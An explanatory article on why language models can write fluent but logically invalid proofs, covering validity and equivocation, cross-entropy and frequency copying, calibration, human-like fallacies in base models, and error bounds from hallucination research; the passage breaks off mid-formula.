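# Plausible reasoning without guaranteed logical consistency in language models

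## Proof, meaning and next-word prediction

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. After training on a very large body of text, it can write fluent answers to questions, including arguments and mathematical proofs. In a proof, each step must follow from the steps before it, and terms must keep the same meaning throughout. Most writing does not have to meet this standard, and training a model to continue text does not directly impose it. A model can therefore write something that has the vocabulary and layout of a proof but contains a step that does not follow. As of late 2026, language models have also proved famous theorems, so their successes need explaining as well as their failures.

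Logicians and the people who build language models use the words "meaning" and "inference" differently. The logicians' definitions are older and more exact, so this section begins with them.

### Validity, soundness, entailment and consistency

An argument is **valid** if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold can travel through time, and so all toasters can travel through time. Both premises and the conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

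A **sound** argument is a valid argument whose premises are also true. For example: all squares are rectangles, all rectangles have four sides, and so all squares have four sides. (Logicians also call a whole system of proof rules sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.)

An argument can be invalid even if its conclusion is true, so a model's correct final answer does not show that its reasoning was valid. Suppose someone argues that all popes live in the Vatican, that John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and that John Paul II is therefore a pope. While he was in office, all three statements were true, but the argument was invalid because a gardener could live in the Vatican too. The same form of argument leads to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

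Premises **entail** a conclusion when it follows validly from them. "Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn" and "Elizabeth does not own a Honda" together entail "Elizabeth owns a Saturn". Entailment requires more than good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts it with the inference from "all swans observed so far have been white" to the conclusion that a particular swan is white. The premise makes the conclusion likely, which is often enough in ordinary life, but the swan may still be black. Much of what people write, and therefore much of the text a language model learns from, consists of this looser kind of reasoning.

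A set of statements is **consistent** if all of them can be true together. "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" are consistent. Adding "Carl is taller than Ann" makes the set inconsistent, even though any two of the three statements are consistent. Similarly, a long text can contradict itself even if no two of its sentences contradict each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) states that premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. An inconsistent set of premises therefore entails every statement, since no situation makes all the premises true. Validity and consistency are nevertheless separate requirements for a text. The argument about the pope is consistent but invalid. A proof can also contain only valid steps but rest on two conflicting assumptions, in which case the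 same assumptions would also prove the opposite result.

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition of a proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow this system. Published proofs skip steps and rely on the reader to fill them in. This makes them readable, but it also makes it hard to tell from the text whether a gap is a harmless omission or a real error.

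### Meaning as a fixed assignment

The phrase "every situation in which the premises are true" relies on a theory of meaning, which logicians call a **semantics**. In the standard version, an interpretation consists of a collection of objects and a function that assigns one of these objects to each name and a set of them to each predicate. The set assigned to "is tall", for example, contains the objects to which the predicate applies. The sentence "Ann is tall" is then true if the object assigned to "Ann" belongs to the set assigned to "is tall". Rules for "and", "not", "all" and similar words determine whether longer sentences are true. The premises Γ entail the conclusion θ, written Γ ⊨ θ, if every interpretation that makes all of Γ true also makes θ true.

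Logicians try many interpretations when they test an argument, but within each one the assignment stays put: a word that occurs in a premise and again in the conclusion has the same meaning both times. A **stable semantics**, in the sense used from here on, is a fixed assignment of this kind, under which an expression means the same, and an inference gets the same verdict, wherever it occurs. (The "stable model semantics" that Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, introduced is a different notion, a way to define what certain computer programs with negation mean.)

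Consider what happens when the assignment moves. A careful surveyor measures the slope of a roof, finds that it is 35 degrees, and writes that down. Someone then argues:

1. Every right angle measures 90 degrees.
2. The surveyor wrote down the right angle.
3. So the surveyor wrote down a right angle.
4. So the surveyor wrote down an angle of 90 degrees.

Lines 1 and 2 are both true as a reader would naturally take them, and line 4 is false. This is possible because "right" means "of 90 degrees" in line 1 and "correct" in line 2. If it means "of 90 degrees" throughout, the argument is valid but line 2 is false. If it means "correct" throughout, line 1 is false, since many correct angles are not 90 degrees. Both premises are true only if the meaning changes between them, and then line 4 does not follow.

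This error is called **equivocation**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an older example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. The first "end" means "finish" and the second means "purpose". The repeated phrase hides the shift from a reader who is checking whether the pieces fit together. The shift is easy to find in a four-line argument, but it may not be easy to find in a forty-page proof where a symbol is defined on page 3 and used slightly differently on page 31.

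Formal languages prevent this kind of ambiguity because their designers give each symbol only one meaning. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, depend on such languages. Language models learn mostly from ordinary language, in which a word can have several meanings.

### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words, given the words so far. Strictly, the units are **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to "your" and "that". These probabilities are conditional, meaning that they depend on the preceding text.

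To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called **sampling**. Always taking the most probable token tends to give dull, repetitive text, and plain sampling occasionally picks a very odd token, so developers usually adjust the distribution with a setting called temperature. In the worked example in *Large Language Models*, a chapter from the same textbook, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, but it does not by itself make an argument more valid, because the most probable next step may not follow logically from the earlier ones.

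The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. **Pretraining** sets those numbers. The training program gives the network a stretch of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers so that this token would have been more probable. Pretraining minimises the **cross-entropy**, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. In the example, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if "all" comes next, and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if "that" comes next. The formula has no separate term for truth or validity.

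During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from the real preceding text, even where its own predictions would have been different. When it generates text, it continues its own output, so a mistake in line 3 of a proof becomes part of the text from which it predicts line 4.

The usual explanation for why predicting words teaches a program about meaning is the **distributional hypothesis**, which holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris described words by their distribution, the range of contexts in which each one occurs, and in the 1950s J. R. Firth popularised the idea that a word is characterised by the words around it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who doesn't know the word "difficult" but sees it next to mentions of steep hills and decisions. If the reader has seen "hard" in the same places,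 they can work out that the two words mean something similar. Neural networks use such patterns by representing tokens as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together for tokens with similar uses. Predicting text well also requires a good deal of knowledge, such as the arithmetic needed to continue "The square root of 4 is" correctly.

Still, distributional similarity differs from a logician's interpretation, which specifies the objects each word applies to and thereby determines which sentences are true. Distributional similarity is the degree to which words appear in similar contexts, and it can be high even for opposites such as "hot" and "cold". "Right" occurs near "angle" in geometry books and near "answer" in many other places. A model can usually separate these uses because its representation of a word depends on the surrounding text, but this does not guarantee that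 "right" will keep one meaning throughout an argument.

### Base models and post-training

A model that has only been through pretraining is a **base model**, and it can be awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's series of models. When the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since lists of such requests exist, but it is no use as an answer.

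Developers therefore add further training, called **post-training**, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to a large collection of instructions. This is still training on prediction, but with more carefully chosen text. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response may be false. In a textbook example about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer begins with an admission of ignorance but then contains the false claim that all bottled processed foods are called smoothies in the US. Training on such pairs still seems to help, as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one.

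The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and training makes successful responses more probable. This change in objective matters a great deal for reasoning because a fluent wrong answer now receives a lower reward than a correct one. If the program checks only the final answer, the reward is an **outcome reward**, and the steps affect it only through that answer. Developers also reward responses for features unrelated to correctness, such as containing certain keywords or having more than thirty sentences.

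Reinforcement learning of this kind works together with the **chain of thought**, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained these steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Current models write them by default, after training that encourages it. The steps often improve the answer, but they are sampled token by token like all the model's text, so a line that begins with "therefore" has no special status inside the program.

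### Errors, guarantees and reasoning

Critics of language models often conflate three different claims: that the models often err, that nothing guarantees they will not err, and that they do not reason. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable at addition, but few people would say that it reasons. A good mathematician does reason, despite making mistakes and having no guarantee of avoiding them.

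How often models err is an empirical question. Jurafsky and Martin write that models are often wrong and can state their errors in very certain language. But error rates vary by model and by kind of task, and they can fall quickly when developers change the training.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the training method does not guarantee logical consistency, because minimising cross-entropy brings a model close to the statistics of its training text without enforcing logical implications. At most, the model picks up strong regularities in the text, including those left by valid reasoning. Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. The first is how much its predictions differ between logically equivalent versions of a prompt. The second, written δ, is how far the probability of a conclusion falls short of 1 when a rule of logic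 licenses that conclusion. The second measure suits only problems where one particular conclusion is due, because a set of premises usually has many valid consequences, and they cannot all have a probability near 1 as the next thing in the text.

A small δ means high reliability, which can be very valuable, but it does not guarantee correctness. If each step in a proof had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a thousand-step proof would be free of error only about 37% of the time. A guarantee has to come from something that excludes errors, such as a proof checker that rejects any formal proof with an illegitimate step. The guarantee applies to the proof that passed the check, so that proof deserves full confidence even if an unreliable model wrote it. Without a checker, somebody still has to read the proofs, even those from a very reliable model.

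Højer also defends the third claim, that language models do not really reason. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function from the current context to a probability distribution over what comes next, and concludes that its apparent logic consists of statistical regularities. The description is accurate, but it seems too general to support the conclusion. A program that applied the rules of logic perfectly to any text of limited length would also be a Markov kernel, with δ equal to zero. Whether a trained network computes something like a rule of inference depends on its internal workings, which the kernel description does not cover. Whether models reason also depends on the definition of "reasoning", and Højer finds that researchers use the word in several incompatible ways.

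The evidence below mainly concerns how often models make mistakes and what, if anything, can guarantee that they have not made any. Words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" are used as shorthand for what models produce, much as Jurafsky and Martin recommend, without implying anything about whether models have minds.

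## Why prediction rewards invalid proofs that look valid

The pretraining loss has no term for validity, but that alone does not make prediction indifferent to validity. If writers nearly always drew the right conclusion from their premises, a model would have to predict right conclusions in order to score well. The argument that prediction rewards invalid proofs therefore also needs a claim about the training text:

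1. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy and nothing else.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text.
3. In some contexts, the training text often continues with an invalid step that has the vocabulary and layout of a valid one.
4. So in those contexts, the best possible predictor gives invalid steps the same large share of its probability.

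Pretraining minimises cross-entropy by definition, and a theorem establishes where cross-entropy is lowest. How often people write invalid proof steps is an empirical question and much harder to settle.

### Why the best predictor copies

Let p stand for the frequencies with which different continuations follow a context in the training text, and q for the probabilities that the model gives them. The cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

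−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The first part is the **entropy** of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is. The second is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's frequencies. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains that the entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal.

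Suppose that after a certain context, the training text continues with a valid step 70% of the time and with one particular invalid step the other 30%. The average loss then depends on how the model divides its probability between the two. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

| Probability given to the valid step | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
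| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

The model that copies the 70–30 split has the lowest loss, 0.61. The model that assigns the valid step a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39, of which 0.61 is entropy and 0.78 is divergence. It does worse than a model that treats the two steps as equally likely, because its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, whenever the invalid step appears. If a model started at 99%, further pretraining on this text would lower that probability towards 70%.

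A larger model could not get below 0.61 nats either. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats the entropy as a floor that remains even for a perfect model, although more information in the context can lower it. He also classes formal proofs as tasks with no such floor, since the problem statement determines what counts as a correct answer. The example is consistent with this because the 0.61 nats come from what people write, and people sometimes write a wrong step even when the problem determines which step is right.

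The calculation doesn't depend on which of the two steps is valid. If 70% of the continuations used the invalid step, the best predictor would give that step a probability of 70%. Prediction rewards a step according to how common it is, so valid and invalid proofs earn the same reward only where they are equally common. Valid steps are presumably far more common in most mathematical writing, so a good predictor of that writing will mostly predict valid steps.

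### When it pays to tell valid from invalid

Now suppose the contexts no longer all look alike to the model, because each contains a clue to its source. Half come from edited lecture notes, where the valid step follows 95% of the time, and half come from a homework forum, where it follows 45% of the time. The overall rate is still 70%, so a model that ignores the clue still has a loss of 0.61 nats. A model that uses the clue has a loss of 0.20 on the lecture notes and 0.69 on the forum, which averages 0.44. Telling the two kinds of context apart therefore lowers the average loss by 0.17 nats, so training favours a model that does it.

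The model that uses the clue predicts better, but it doesn't always reason better. On the forum, it gives the invalid step a probability of 55%, compared with 30% from the model that ignored the clue. The clue in this example is also unrelated to logic, so a model could detect it from spelling or page layout without checking whether any step follows from earlier ones.

The general rule comes from information theory, and *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) states the identity behind it. Let Y be the next piece of text, S the information about the context that the model already uses, and V some further fact about the context, such as which of the possible next steps would be valid. The most that the model can gain by also using V is

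I(Y; V | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, V)

Here H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the next text that remains once the model has used S. The gain, called the conditional mutual information, is zero exactly when Y and V are independent given S. In that case, among contexts that the model already treats alike, the next text has the same distribution whichever steps would be valid, so working out the logic would not improve the model's predictions.

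Mathematical text probably seldom meets this condition exactly, because many authors check their steps. What they write therefore depends partly on what is valid, so a model can gain some predictive accuracy by tracking validity. The gain may be small if simpler clues, such as source and style, already account for most of the difference. It also counts only in proportion to the share of training text that consists of arguments. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates a gain of this kind for a hidden marker of whether a text is true. Experiments with corpora that deliberately mix correct and incorrect text test when models learn to separate the two.

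### How closely trained models copy

A trained model only approximates the best possible predictor. Some of the best evidence that base models approximate it closely comes from their answers to factual and mathematical questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

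They expect calibration to arise because pretraining reduces the loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most likely answers to those questions would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. In tests on four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

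The calibration broke down when the same models wrote a chain of thought first, as Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted. To adjust its confidence, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to reach a given answer before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on a long derivation. The copying argument therefore has good support for short answers and weaker support for long proofs. The theorem about the best predictor still applies, but a trained model may be further from that predictor for proofs, and its errors need not match the frequency of errors in its training text. Training on instructions with reinforcement learning also broke the calibration.

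Matching the frequencies of the training text is also different from matching frequencies described in a prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), base models from three families sampled from stated distributions better than their instruction-tuned versions, but every base model failed when the target distribution had five options.

### Taking the most probable step

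If a model gives an invalid step 30% of its probability, developers can make it write that step less than 30% of the time by lowering the temperature or always choosing the most probable continuation. In the 70–30 example, always choosing the most probable continuation produces the valid step every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues analysed this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They treat the training text as the work of several experts who answer the same kinds of question equally often. The predictor with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of these experts. Since an average cannot be higher than its highest member, plain sampling from this predictor never does better than the best expert. Sampling at a low temperature, however, works like a majority vote among the experts, which can beat all of them if they make their mistakes on different questions.

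Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training models to predict moves from records of human games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another saw only games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the play in its training games was not varied enough, and their measurements of common positions fit that explanation. They also say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Voting alone is therefore unlikely to explain how models have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved.

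Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same pattern with invented facts. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The result depends on the experts' errors being independent, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

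Choosing the most probable step doesn't remove a misconception that many authors share. After the forum contexts in the earlier example, the invalid step has a probability of 55%, so a program that always takes the most probable step will write the invalid one every time. Proofs also present a problem that is mostly absent in chess, because an author can phrase a valid step in many ways, which divide the probability between them, while a familiar mistake may have one standard wording.

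Most people make certain logical errors. In some experiments, psychologists give people a rule such as "if a card has a T, it has a 7", add one fact about the card, and ask what follows. Inferring the 7 from the T (*modus ponens*) is valid. Inferring the T from the 7 (*affirming the consequent*) is invalid, because other cards may have a 7 too. According to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, about 100% of people draw the first inference and about 75% draw the second, but only about 60% draw the valid inference from "no 7" to "no T" (*modus tollens*). So in these experiments people draw an invalid inference more often than a valid one. These rates come from the laboratory and could be quite different in written text.

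Language models make some of the same reasoning mistakes as people. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) tested models on classic reasoning problems and found that human-like fallacies rose from 18% of answers in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4. It suggests that models may learn these patterns from human text. A follow-up, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), tested 38 models on 383 new problems, each built so that a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular fallacy. In one of the theory's standard examples, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. Many people conclude that Mary has an ace, but John could have the queen and Sally could still have a king.

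Models that users ranked as more capable did not get more of these problems right, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted human fallacy (a correlation of 0.36). Richardson and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Many of the models had gone through post-training, so the result does not isolate the effect of prediction.

Computer code offers a more direct test, because programmers keep records of their mistakes. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 known bugs from Java projects and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. They compared each model's next line with the original bug and its later fix. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. Public archives contain both versions of such code, so a model that reproduces the frequencies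 in its training data would produce each version some of the time. The models had probably seen some of these files in training, so the results are good evidence of copying but don't reliably show how often models write bugs in new code. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

### Invalid steps in careful text

Developers could not avoid the problem just by training on good textbooks and papers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about how researchers test base models, that good textbooks print wrong solutions on purpose, for example to teach students to avoid a common mistake. In the training text of OLMo, an open language model, they found a demonstration of a common error about supply and demand and another of how a student might get a problem in Bayesian inference wrong. Neither passage is a flaw in the text, so a filter for factual accuracy would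 probably keep both.

The order of such a passage affects what a model can predict. If the book announces a common mistake before showing it, a model can learn that invalid steps tend to follow such announcements. If the book shows the wrong solution first and explains the mistake afterwards, the preceding text may not distinguish it from a correct one. The best predictor will then assign the wrong solution a probability that matches its frequency in books. Chan and colleagues describe a base model that answers a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explains why C is incorrect, which is a perfectly good continuation of a textbook. An automatic grader that reads only the first letter would record an error in reasoning.

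Authors also make unintended mistakes. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study he and four colleagues did for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post papers before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

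| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Gehrunger thinks the drop in the later papers probably happened because authors ran an AI check before posting. He adds that some later papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

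These percentages only roughly indicate how often careful text contains invalid steps. A counterexample proves that a theorem is false as stated, so its proof must contain an invalid step or a false assumption. But the search would miss faulty proofs of true theorems and could miss false theorems too, so the true share of papers with an invalid step may be higher.

The share of individual steps that are invalid is certainly much lower, because a paper can contain hundreds of steps and one bad step is enough to invalidate a theorem's proof. The 30% in the worked example is therefore far too high for research mathematics. A model that perfectly copied the frequencies in such papers would rarely write an invalid step, although it might still write one somewhere in a long proof. Invalid steps are presumably more common in student work and online arguments. A model can also make errors that don't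 come from copying, even if its training text contains none.

### A test of base models

Chan and colleagues argue from these points that researchers should not test reasoning in base models the way they usually do. They compare the practice to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's sex from the same images. If the classifier did this less well for older patients, that would not show that a system built to recognise sex would have the same bias. A base model is trained to continue text plausibly, so in their view its correct conclusions are incidental to its objective, and its incorrect ones are not failed attempts to be correct.

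To show how a model could produce valid conclusions without any logic, they imagine one that consists of just two circuits. A **circuit** is a part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. Earlier research had found both of these in real models:

- The *indirect object identification* circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names in the text, suppresses the one that has already occurred twice, and outputs the one that is left, "Mary".
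- An *induction head* repeats sequences. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in the text and "Harry" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Potter".

Chan and colleagues apply the two circuits to six short arguments, each of which ends with "Therefore,".

| | First premise | Second premise | Output of the circuits | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
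| E2 | Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Ann did not have lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E3 | Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E4 | Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E5 | If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |
| E6 | Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |

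In E1, "Ann" occurs twice and "Sam" once, so the first circuit outputs "Sam". The induction head then copies "made dinner", the words that followed "Sam" earlier. In E5, "Sam" occurs twice, so the same procedure produces "Ann had lunch". This does not follow, since Sam may have made dinner for some other reason. The procedure never uses the meaning of "if", "or" or "and". Someone who saw only E1 to E4 might well conclude that the model had learned some logic.

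Chan and colleagues then tested 13 real base models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 prompts of the valid form E1, then changed the second premise of each to make a matching prompt of the invalid form E5. For every prompt, they checked whether the model's output began with the sentence that the two circuits would produce, including the full stop, so answers such as "we cannot say" did not count as matches.

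Most of the models produced the predicted sentence for most prompts of both forms. A few were outliers, notably the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, which produced it often for valid prompts but much less often for invalid ones. Chan and colleagues read the outliers' outputs and found no sign that these models had avoided the fallacy. They tended instead to give other invalid or irrelevant conclusions, for instance by changing the tense or mixing the two activities into "Ann had dinner". This reasonably explains individual outputs, but not why the form of the argument made such a difference to the Gemma model.

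The experiment shows that many base models complete this fallacy as readily as they complete a valid argument, but it is weaker evidence about why. Chan and colleagues measured outputs and did not look for the two circuits inside the 13 models. The models may also have picked up the fallacy from people, about three-quarters of whom make it in the laboratory. And after the premises of E5 and the word "Therefore," a text has few natural continuations other than the fallacy.

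The test also used a temperature of 0, so it recorded only the most probable continuation. Suppose that the two forms were equally common, and that the predicted sentence followed the valid form 100% of the time and the invalid form 75% of the time, as in the laboratory figures. The best predictor would distinguish the forms, because doing so would reduce its average loss by about 0.10 nats. But its most probable output would be the predicted sentence in both cases, so this test would show no sensitivity to validity. Comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the sentence after each form would show whether they distinguish the two.

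If valid conclusions are more common than invalid ones in the training text, a base model predicts them for a systematic reason, so Chan and colleagues' description of its valid conclusions as "coincidental" is too strong. But that reason is their frequency, and it disappears in contexts where a fallacy is more common.

One objection Chan and colleagues answer is that the line between base models and post-trained models is blurred, because developers often mix instructions and worked solutions into the pretraining text, which has lasting benefits for reasoning. They accept this but reply that developers still don't deliberately exclude faulty reasoning from pretraining text, so it remains a noisy signal of correctness. The reply is fair, but noise weakens a signal without removing it, and the lecture-note example shows that a model can gain from a clue that is right only some of the time.

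Other researchers have steered base models into following instructions, and even into writing long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Chan and colleagues accept these methods as ways to make sure that a model is attempting the task, which a researcher has to establish before treating a wrong answer as a failure of reasoning. They also accept that a base model's benchmark scores help predict how well it will do after post-training. But they are concerned that when scores improve after post-training, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from better compliance with instructions.

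They do consider it fair to judge post-trained models by correctness. In instruction tuning, only the response counts towards the loss. A special marker, which should not occur in the pretraining text, shows where the response begins. The marker works like the clue about lecture notes, because what follows it is nearly always a good answer. A model that copies the frequencies of this text therefore produces good answers much more often. Whether the steps also become more valid depends on whether the selection of examples and any later rewards are based on the steps or only on the answers.

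## Why errors arise even from correct training text

A model trained only on correct proofs has no invalid steps to copy, but it can still write invalid proofs because its training set is only a sample of the distribution of such text, and real models match that distribution imperfectly. A model that matched it exactly would write only correct proofs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on a model's error rate that holds even if its training text contains no errors. They did so by comparing the task of writing text with the task of judging whether a given text is acceptable.

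### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible strings, such as documents or answers, into valid strings V and errors E. "Valid" has a broader meaning here than in logic. A whole string is valid if it is not an error, so a correctly spelled greeting and "I don't know" both count. To apply the result to proofs, one can put a written proof in V if all its steps are logically valid, and in E otherwise.

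Let p again be the distribution of the text and q the model's probabilities. Since the text contains no errors, p assigns all its probability to V. The model's error rate is the total probability q assigns to E.

The judging task is called **Is-It-Valid**. Half of the test strings come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this task if its probabilities serve as the test: a string counts as valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test strings that get the wrong label. Kalai and colleagues proved that

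error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that q and p assign to the strings above the threshold.

The proof considers the two ways to mislabel a string:

- **An error lies above the threshold.** The test picks it with probability 1/(2|E|), which is what it adds to the misclassification rate. The model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the error rate.
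- **A valid string lies at or below the threshold.** Let m be the total probability that p gives to such strings. They add m/2 to the misclassification rate. The model gives at least m − δ to everything at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least m − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to errors.

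Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

Suppose there are 10 equally likely valid strings and 1,000 errors. A model gives five of the valid strings a probability of 0.1 each and spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over the other 1,005 strings. Each of those gets about 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.001. The model labels every error correctly but mislabels five valid strings, which make up a quarter of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.25. Both p and q give the five strings above the threshold a total probability of 0.5, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.49, and the true error rate is 0.5 × 1,000/1,005, or 0.4975.

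The table compares this model with four others on the same strings. The last column gives the cross-entropy, measured against p.

| Model's probabilities | Misclassification rate | δ | Bound | True error rate | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 1,010 strings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.92 |
| 0.1 for each of five valid strings, the rest spread evenly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.4975 | 4.95 |
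| 0.2 for each of five valid strings, 0 for everything else | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.07 for each valid string, 0.3 for a single error | 0.0005 | 0 | −0.009 | 0.3 | 2.66 |
| 0.1 for each valid string | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 2.30 |

The model in the third row never makes an error, because it outputs only the five strings it has learned. But it is badly calibrated, and its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to five strings that occur. Pretraining discourages such a model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. So pretraining should make δ small if the model is flexible enough, as with the calibration of short answers.

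The fourth row shows a limitation of the bound that matters for proofs. This model writes the same error 30% of the time, but the bound is below zero and so rules nothing out. The Is-It-Valid test spreads errors evenly over E, so one frequent error among a thousand hardly affects the misclassification rate. The bound is informative about models that fail to recognise many valid strings or many errors, but it is of little use for a model that repeats a single fallacy.

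### Facts that appear only once

For some kinds of fact, no training method can achieve a low misclassification rate. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model's probabilities cannot depend on that date. One could draw the date at random after training without changing the model, so a classifier can do no better than chance on that person.

To estimate how often such gaps matter, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already used it to show that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at about the rate at which facts appear only once in its training data. The 2025 paper extends this to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". With N training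 examples, it proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

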